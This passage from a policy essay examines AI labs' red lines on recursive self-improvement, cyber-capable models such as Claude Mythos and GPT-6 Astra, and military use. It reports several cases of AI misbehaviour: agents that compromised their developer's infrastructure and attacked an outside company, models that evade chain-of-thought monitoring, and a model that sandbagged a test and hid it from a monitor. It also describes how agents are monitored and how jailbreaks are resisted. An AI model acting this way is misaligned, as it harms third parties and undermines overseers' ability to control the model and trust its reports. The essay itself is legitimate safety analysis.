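| AL3 | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | More than 64% | Allowed | Allowed |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% | Doubtful, since supervising may not count as assisting | Allowed |
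| AL5 | Everything | None in any area measured | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless someone authorised the whole process |

These figures are also self-reported, and Anthropic based them on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that AI systems may end up evaluating work that AI did. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the result "the clearest indication yet" that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and Claude could lead a quarter of the research without the research going any faster, for example if everyone was still waiting for the same computers.

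### Why they carry on

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the Global Call and also directs his company's research towards recursive self-improvement. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that he believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He recalls that OpenAI reasoned similarly around 2017, when it decided it needed far more computing power than it had planned. He also says he does not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research. His reason therefore depends entirely on OpenAI having rivals, since a lab without rivals would be at the frontier however slowly it worked.

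Anthropic gives a similar reason. It thinks slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". A pause by one lab would change who was in front without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

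In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as in its sequel, Amodei (2026) justifies building AI in general by pointing to its benefits and to authoritarian rivals. He is more doubtful about self-improvement, which he says developers must pursue "very carefully, if at all". He also says it has begun across the industry, and links to Pachocki's essay in support. Pachocki thinks OpenAI must pursue self-improvement to keep its place among companies like Amodei's, so each company's progress gives the other a reason to continue.

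Pachocki sees defence as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks it will take powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents. The need for this defence depends largely on what other developers build, though it can also depend on what the defender builds. In July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company.

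Faster safety research would be a benefit even without rivals. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Anthropic tested something close to this in an experiment published in April 2026, on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves.

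This is an impressive result on a real safety problem. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Safety problems with a clear score are probably the easiest to automate. It is harder to score whether a model more capable than its supervisors has acquired a dangerous goal.

The benefit also depends on how much of the automated research goes to safety. According to Mint, in a sample week in July Anthropic gave safety about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-led work. Anthropic calls these conservative estimates and notes that some safety research needs people more than computers. Still, one would expect a larger share if faster safety research were the main reason for automating.

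Pachocki could reply that the two kinds of research are hard to separate. He says that OpenAI's concrete advances in alignment have generally been intertwined with advances in capability. His example is chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's main tool for monitoring models, in which a developer reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This became possible only with models that reason at length. But he reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, partly because newer, more capable models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

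The benefits are good reasons to automate research eventually, but they would still be available to a developer that took longer. OpenAI acknowledges this when it says that the benefits "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". The main reason to automate quickly is competition from rivals, including those whose AI a developer may have to defend against.

### How supervision thins

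If self-improvement without human help were banned, companies could still easily drift toward it, because they remove the help a little at a time and each step looks reasonable. At Anthropic, people used to write the code, but Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. People moved on to reviewing code but could not keep up with Claude, and an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change as well. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which is a good reason to use it, but it also makes it easier for people to read less of the code themselves.

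The company's monitoring figures show that people could now read only a small part of the work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for more automated checks, and about 50 of those reached a person. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two in every thousand. Together, the figures imply that the second system sends about one transcript in a million, or fewer, to a person. Researchers also supervise their own agents, so people see far more of the work than that. But they increasingly approve a goal and a result while knowing little about what happened in between.

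Neither red line specifies whether people have to approve each experiment, each training run or the research programme as a whole. At OpenAI, people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". A company could leave all of those decisions to people while AI did everything else, and truthfully say that people had authorised every improvement.

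Anthropic thinks people's clearest remaining advantage in research is in choosing what to work on. To see how long this might last, it deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how things had turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The gap in judgement is therefore still considerable, though it may be closing.

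Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in *Import AI 455* (2026) that there is at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He says he holds this view reluctantly.

Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, instead propose in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers train AI specifically to do research together with people, from the first idea to the experiments. They think this is safer than self-improvement and easier to achieve. It would give the word "assistance" some meaning, since people would have to contribute to the work, not merely approve it. But a lab that keeps people in every step may be slower than one that does not. If it believed it had to stay at the frontier, it would then be tempted to remove people one step at a time.

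A rule about one system might also do little to slow the research. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, to more secure environments because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, across the training runs OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. This replacement happened within one company, whereas people usually apply the replaceability premise to rival companies.

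### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic's safety policy is more precise than either red line, but Anthropic has had trouble keeping it precise. In October 2024, the company added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It split the threshold in two in March 2025 and kept only the more demanding one in February 2026. It revised that one in April and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold was meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

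The July version has the two tests described earlier, and only one has to be met. The first is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is met if the pace of AI progress doubles or Anthropic expects it to. That pace is compared with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate that lasted for at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. The second test also requires that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

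If computing power kept growing at its normal rate, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, which together is worth a ninefold increase in scale. Twice that pace would mean an 81-fold increase. Automated research can improve algorithms much sooner than it can build data centres, so computing power might still grow only threefold. Algorithms would then have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal progress in one.

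Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count steady or slowing progress as passing the threshold, even if it estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI, because whatever is holding progress back may continue to do so. This makes sense if the aim is to detect a runaway process. But it also means that AI could be responsible for most of a company's progress without triggering the second test. That would leave only the first test, which requires AI to replace every researcher.

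METR made a related criticism of an earlier Anthropic risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's overall argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before research was fully automated. Anthropic's current policy concedes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but Anthropic has not yet added any.

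The threshold and the red lines also cover different events. A lab could pass Anthropic's threshold by doubling its pace, yet cross neither red line if people approved and helped with every experiment. A model that trained a slightly better copy of itself unasked would cross the Beijing line without measurably changing the pace of AI, so a company that watches only for faster progress could miss it.

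### Whether the loop has begun

Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its next generation. If "drastically" means at least twice as fast, he is describing something very close to the second test in his company's policy.

Other evidence suggests that AI is making researchers much more productive, but it doesn't show how much faster AI itself is improving. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR warns, based on its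 own research, that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Even a correct estimate of this kind would not measure the overall pace of progress, because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose choosing directions and checking results used to take a fifth of a project's time, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The project then takes 28% as long as before, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would be only five times as fast. Waiting for computing power imposes a similar limit. OpenAI says that, for these reasons, overall progress will probably not keep up with its figures on agents, although it believes agents are meaningfully accelerating research.

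In spring 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He was writing before the summer that Amodei describes, so both could be right. Todd also reports Epoch AI's view that its combined index of benchmarks began rising faster in early 2024. AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code at that time (the share was still in the low single digits a year later), so something else must have caused most of that acceleration. Anthropic points out that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. Progress is fast, but a faster trend is weak evidence of a self-improvement loop if part of the acceleration came before the automation.

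The best evidence is inside the companies, and outsiders have seen little of it. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), along with the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

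Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair and consistent with caring about the net-effect premise, since a detailed account of what works would help everyone go faster. But the redactions prevent the public from checking the claim that much of the current urgency depends on. So far, there is strong evidence that AI speeds up research work, but only limited published evidence that it has doubled the pace of AI progress.

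### What a three-month lead would be worth

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind. If no self-improvement loop has begun, the leader's models are better by three months of ordinary progress. A leader that stops for three months to work on safety loses its lead, but it can hope to compete again later, as companies have overtaken one another before. This makes holding back a tolerable risk, so the claim that a careful lab must never fall behind is hard to defend.

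Now suppose that AI doubles the leader's pace, and that the rival's pace doubles when it reaches the same point three months later. By then the leader has made six months' worth of progress at the original pace, so the gap in capability has doubled. The lead in time is still three months, because the rival reaches each level three months after the leader did. This holds however much AI speeds up progress, as long as the rival gets the same speedup at each level.

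A loop would therefore make a short lead much more valuable to a developer that wants to win, without giving more time to one that wants to be careful. A leader that kept going would also have twice as much new capability to check each month. Automated safety research could make up for this by getting more done in three months, which is the best reason for a careful lab to want it. The leader might also lengthen its lead in time if it had more computing power than its rival or kept its best research tools to itself. But if those tools leaked, it might lose its lead altogether.

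A loop would raise the benefit of being first, but also the risk a developer adds (*a* in the earlier notation). Each improvement would speed up the next, and the developer's success would show rivals that the method works. The prospect of a loop therefore strengthens the case for reaching one before a careless rival does and, equally, the case for an agreement that nobody should reach one.

### Approached or crossed

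Under the Global Call's looser wording, the published evidence does not suggest that anyone has crossed the line. People at both companies authorise the research, and Anthropic found no area of it where Claude worked fully autonomously. But this wording would hardly restrain the companies later, since a manager's approval satisfies it.

The Beijing wording concerns what a system can do, so figures on how people currently use Claude cannot settle whether the line has been crossed. Systems still seem some way from being able to build a complete successor. Agents often need help with a day's work, and they choose worse directions than a researcher who is thinking well. But both companies have deliberately moved much closer to the line within a year.

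The Beijing scientists did not say how large an improvement has to be to cross the line. On the strictest reading, a system crosses it if it could make even a slightly better version of itself unaided. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Models that can do this, and can run a research project for hundreds of hours, could probably improve a copy of themselves a little if someone gave them access to it. Developers may therefore have already crossed the strict line, and control over access is what prevents self-improvement.

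The difference between the two wordings would matter a great deal if OpenAI met its March 2028 target for an automated researcher. A system that needed a supervisor's permission but no longer needed help would comply with the Global Call's example and violate the Beijing line.

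## The release of models with dangerous cyber capabilities

The red lines on cyberattacks differ much as those on self-improvement do. The Beijing scientists would forbid any system able to carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own, while the Global Call's example concerns only the uncontrolled release of such systems. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model that could do much of what both red lines describe, and each had to decide who could use it.

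### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It gave access to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, members could use $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in their own code before Mythos or a similar model became widely available. Anthropic also donated $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software.

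The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos, tested a month later, finished the first simulation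 in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

These simulations had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

Mythos's skill at hacking came from general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, not from training specifically on security tasks. This supports the replaceability premise, because every rival wants a model that is better at coding, and such a model will probably be better at hacking too. But it also makes it hard to say that Anthropic built Mythos to arm defenders, since Anthropic built a stronger general model and then had to decide what to do about its cyber capabilities.

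### The case for building and the case for limiting access

The head-start argument is a version of the frontier argument. Its premise is that attackers will soon get these capabilities from some developer. If defenders get them first, they can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Only a careful developer would make sure that defenders do, so a careful developer should be the first to build models with these capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) takes a similar view, saying that such models should help defenders deal with vulnerabilities "before attackers do".

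The argument involves two decisions, whether to build a dangerous model and how widely to release it. Once such a model exists, its developer should limit access if a general release would help attackers more than legitimate users. Accepting this requires no assumption about rivals, so someone who thinks Anthropic should never have trained Mythos can still approve of Glasswing. The case for building the model is harder to make, because it holds only if attackers would have obtained the capability at about the same time anyway and defenders would not otherwise have had it first.

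Suppose, for illustration, that a careless developer will release a model with dangerous cyber capabilities in twelve months. A careful developer that gives defenders a similar model today gives them a twelve-month head start. But if a second careful developer would have done the same in five months, defenders would have had seven months anyway, so the first developer adds only five. That gain disappears if the first developer's success speeds up the careless release by five months more than the second developer's success would have. The benefit of building first therefore depends on what other careful developers would have done, as well as careless ones.

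### How soon OpenAI caught up

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It puts the April version of Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. That implies a gap of four or five months, but with wide uncertainty, since the 90% interval for Mythos alone runs from three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was very close to an earlier internal version of Mythos, which led some people to say that Anthropic had no real lead.

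Later results suggest that the lead was real but brief. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, has a benchmark of long attack scenarios. The figures for Mythos come from Epoch AI's collection, and those for Astra and Sol come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average success on long attack scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
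| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | about 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

If these scores are comparable, OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview with Sol and passed it by a wide margin with Astra, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic was right that others would soon have the capability. But OpenAI also restricted its strongest cyber features, so its progress doesn't yet show that a careless developer would have built such a model. A more important deadline for defenders is when anyone can download a model this strong, and downloadable models have usually trailed the best ones by only months.

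### What defenders did with the time

Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations using Mythos publicly recorded about 2.4 times as many vulnerabilities rated high or critical in April as the 2025 baseline, and about 3.6 times as many in May. It expected further increases because organisations often record a flaw some time after finding it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos was as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

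Defenders clearly used the time, but these figures count flaws that organisations recorded, not flaws they fixed. A fix also protects people only once they install it. It is unclear, too, how much of the increase came from Mythos. Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small, openly available models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large codebase. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on the code.

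Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was a large advance at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage at finding them on a fixed budget is less certain. This is a problem for the head-start argument, because defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws, while attackers need a working exploit. If older models could have found most of these flaws, Anthropic could have given defenders much of the same benefit by paying for their use of those models. The best reply is that a working exploit also helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real and judge how urgent it is. This could matter a lot, because security teams have limited time to check what AI finds.

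AISI found that Mythos kept improving as it used more computing power, up to the limit of the test. Willison (2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders would then have to spend more on finding exploits than attackers spend on using them. On that view, a head start for defenders is most useful to organisations that can afford to keep searching, and its value fades as they write new code. Glasswing's members make software that many others depend on, so their fixes can spread widely, but an organisation that runs its own neglected code gets little from the programme.

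### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the higher of its two cyber thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two ways for a model to reach "Critical", and either is enough:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end, "given only a high level desired goal".

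At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Safeguards must also reduce the risk sufficiently during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The Global Call's organisers cited this commitment as an example of a company putting a red line into operation, so Astra was an early test of what the commitment meant.

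On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that many Astra workloads were still on hold, while others that met the new requirements continued. The new monitoring used up computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitored. (OpenAI had separately paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved.)

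OpenAI therefore held back only part of the work on Astra. The framework arguably allows this, since it requires only that OpenAI specify the safeguards before continuing, and OpenAI listed new controls on the day it announced the hold. On a stricter reading, "halt" meant stopping all development until OpenAI had written down a Critical standard. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it still described an update as forthcoming, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way.

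On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation. In one test, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the browser's official release, which had protections that the first build lacked. Astra also broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

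Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company looking for an excuse could have used this result, and the vagueness of "many" systems in its own definition, to argue that Astra didn't meet the definition. OpenAI deserves some credit for deciding that Astra did meet it.

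### Who got which capabilities

OpenAI planned for both people misusing Astra and Astra itself taking unauthorised harmful actions. It trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass its refusals. On one set of jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Other programs monitor conversations and can block answers. A further system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end the task. OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this included work unrelated to security.

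On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. How much OpenAI trusts a customer determines what they can do with the model.

| Access | Who gets it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Astra refuses most work that could serve attack as well as defence |
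| Standard | Other customers | Defensive tasks such as reviewing code; in tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to prove a flaw by exploiting it |
| Advanced | A small group of testers first, then vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Blue access, Astra completed 92% of the same requests and 76.9% of red-teaming tasks (authorised practice attacks) |

Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, whereas OpenAI sold Astra widely and tried to withhold only its most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's approach lets many more people benefit from the model, but it also lets many more try to get around the safeguards.

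There is little public evidence on whether these restrictions held. *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on the news aggregator FeedBagel, lists a report that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos. The claim is unconfirmed and, even if true, would not show that anyone had used the model in an attack. The evidence on Astra comes mainly from tests before its release. Four private firms tried to jailbreak it and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it says it has addressed.

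The system card also gives a reason for caution about future thresholds. When testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra did this only when instructed, and OpenAI found it better behaved than Sol in most other respects. But a company can apply a threshold only if its tests show what a model can do, and a model that learned to underperform without being told to could be wrongly judged to fall below the threshold.

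### Whether a controlled release crosses the red line

On a plain reading, both models cross the Beijing line, because it concerns what a system is able to do. An attacker who took over a real company's network as Mythos took over the simulated one could cause serious financial losses. One objection is that AISI's simulation had no active defenders, so it did not prove that Mythos could do this. That objection is harder to make for Astra, which broke through the protections of a real browser and a real operating system, although Irregular's results do not rule it out. If the line was crossed, the companies crossed it when they trained the models, and restricting access afterwards did not change that.

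Neither release clearly crosses the Global Call's line on "uncontrolled release". Anthropic chose its partners, and OpenAI put filters between most customers and Astra's strongest skills. But control is a matter of degree, and it can fail later. If someone published a jailbreak that reliably unlocked Astra's full abilities, or stole the weights of either model, the release would become uncontrolled without any further decision by the company. So a company cannot be sure on release day that it has complied.

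The head-start argument is compatible with the Global Call's line but conflicts with the Beijing one, which would forbid building such a model even for defenders. If every developer obeyed the Beijing line, both defenders and attackers would be limited to weaker models. The argument for giving defenders something stronger starts from the expectation that someone will not obey.

### Milestones or triggers

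OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying that it could not rule out a Critical capability. One objection is that a threshold a company announces and passes within a month has become a milestone. Test results that show a model is dangerous also advertise its capabilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* cited Astra's perfect score on a hacking benchmark as evidence that it "drastically outperforms" Sol, though OpenAI had warned that Astra's exposure to old vulnerabilities might have inflated the score. Critics of company policies also worry that each threshold a company passes safely makes the next one easier to pass.

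The companies reply that thresholds were always meant to trigger safeguards, not bans. OpenAI wrote in August that it created its framework as a guide for identifying progress and planning how to respond, and the 2025 version already said that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". Anthropic takes a similar position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

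This reply is mostly right about what the companies promised. The threshold also led OpenAI to delay some of the work on Astra, add much more monitoring and withhold the strongest capabilities from most customers. But outsiders still have little reason to expect that a threshold would ever stop a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of the company's own leaders, advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The full report on the safeguards is private, partly because attackers could use it. Outsiders know that Astra refused 91.5% of one set of jailbreaks, but they can't easily find out what score would have prevented its release.

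## Military use, and refusing work that a rival will accept

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted who could use their strongest cyber models. A developer can also restrict what a customer does with a model it already has. Google and Anthropic both set such limits on weapons and surveillance. Google removed its limits in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic refused to remove its last two, although the customer was the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) and other developers were ready to take the work.

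### Google's changed pledge

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google dropped the list when it revised its principles in 2025. *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the revision, gives reasons for the new principles but does not mention the old list.

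Google wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published common principles, and that it now understood the risks better. It also cited global competition, said that "democracies should lead in AI development", and wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

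In place of the list, Google promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". It also said it would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on widely available technology. This last test resembles marginal risk, since a military that can buy the same technology elsewhere gains little from Google.

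But that idea is hard to reconcile with the point about democracies. If other American companies would do the weapons work anyway, the country does not need Google's help to lead. If they would not, Google's pledge was having an effect, and Google cannot justify dropping it by saying that others would do the work. Google could reasonably reply that a democracy needs its best companies to compete for the work, but the post does not argue this or explain why supporting national security has to include the uses Google had ruled out.

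### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

Anthropic's limits were narrower than Google's old pledge. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

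That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. The department was using the replaceability premise as a bargaining point. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, after which he might designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

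Two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, mainly because current models are too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and Anthropic had offered to help improve them. The Global Call's examples go further. They also cover surveillance of foreigners and would prohibit killing without human control, however reliable the weapon was.

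Amodei also promised a smooth handover if the department preferred another supplier. Anthropic was therefore refusing to take part in these uses, but not trying to stop the department from finding a company that would.

The department's best argument is that officials should decide how the military uses AI, because they answer to voters and courts for how they fight wars and a software company does not. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of something the military depends on. Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions. Its two limits were only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing. This makes it less likely that they would have caused Claude to fail during a battle, but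 it does not settle who should decide how the military uses it.

### Two court rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

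In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the first law. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also held that the law concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that the government could give no reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

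In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as requiring only a reasonable judgement of risk, whatever the supplier's intentions, while the dissenting judge thought it required malice. The majority relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused government requests, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

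Hegseth's wider boycott is therefore no longer in force, but the department can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what its contractors supply. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him on 20 November complaining that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which is much more than the two limits Anthropic says it defended.

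### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

| Subject | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allows it | No intentional surveillance of Americans at home, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
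| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons while models are unreliable and proper oversight is missing | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | Contract terms only; Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude | Contract terms, access only through the cloud, screening programs that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

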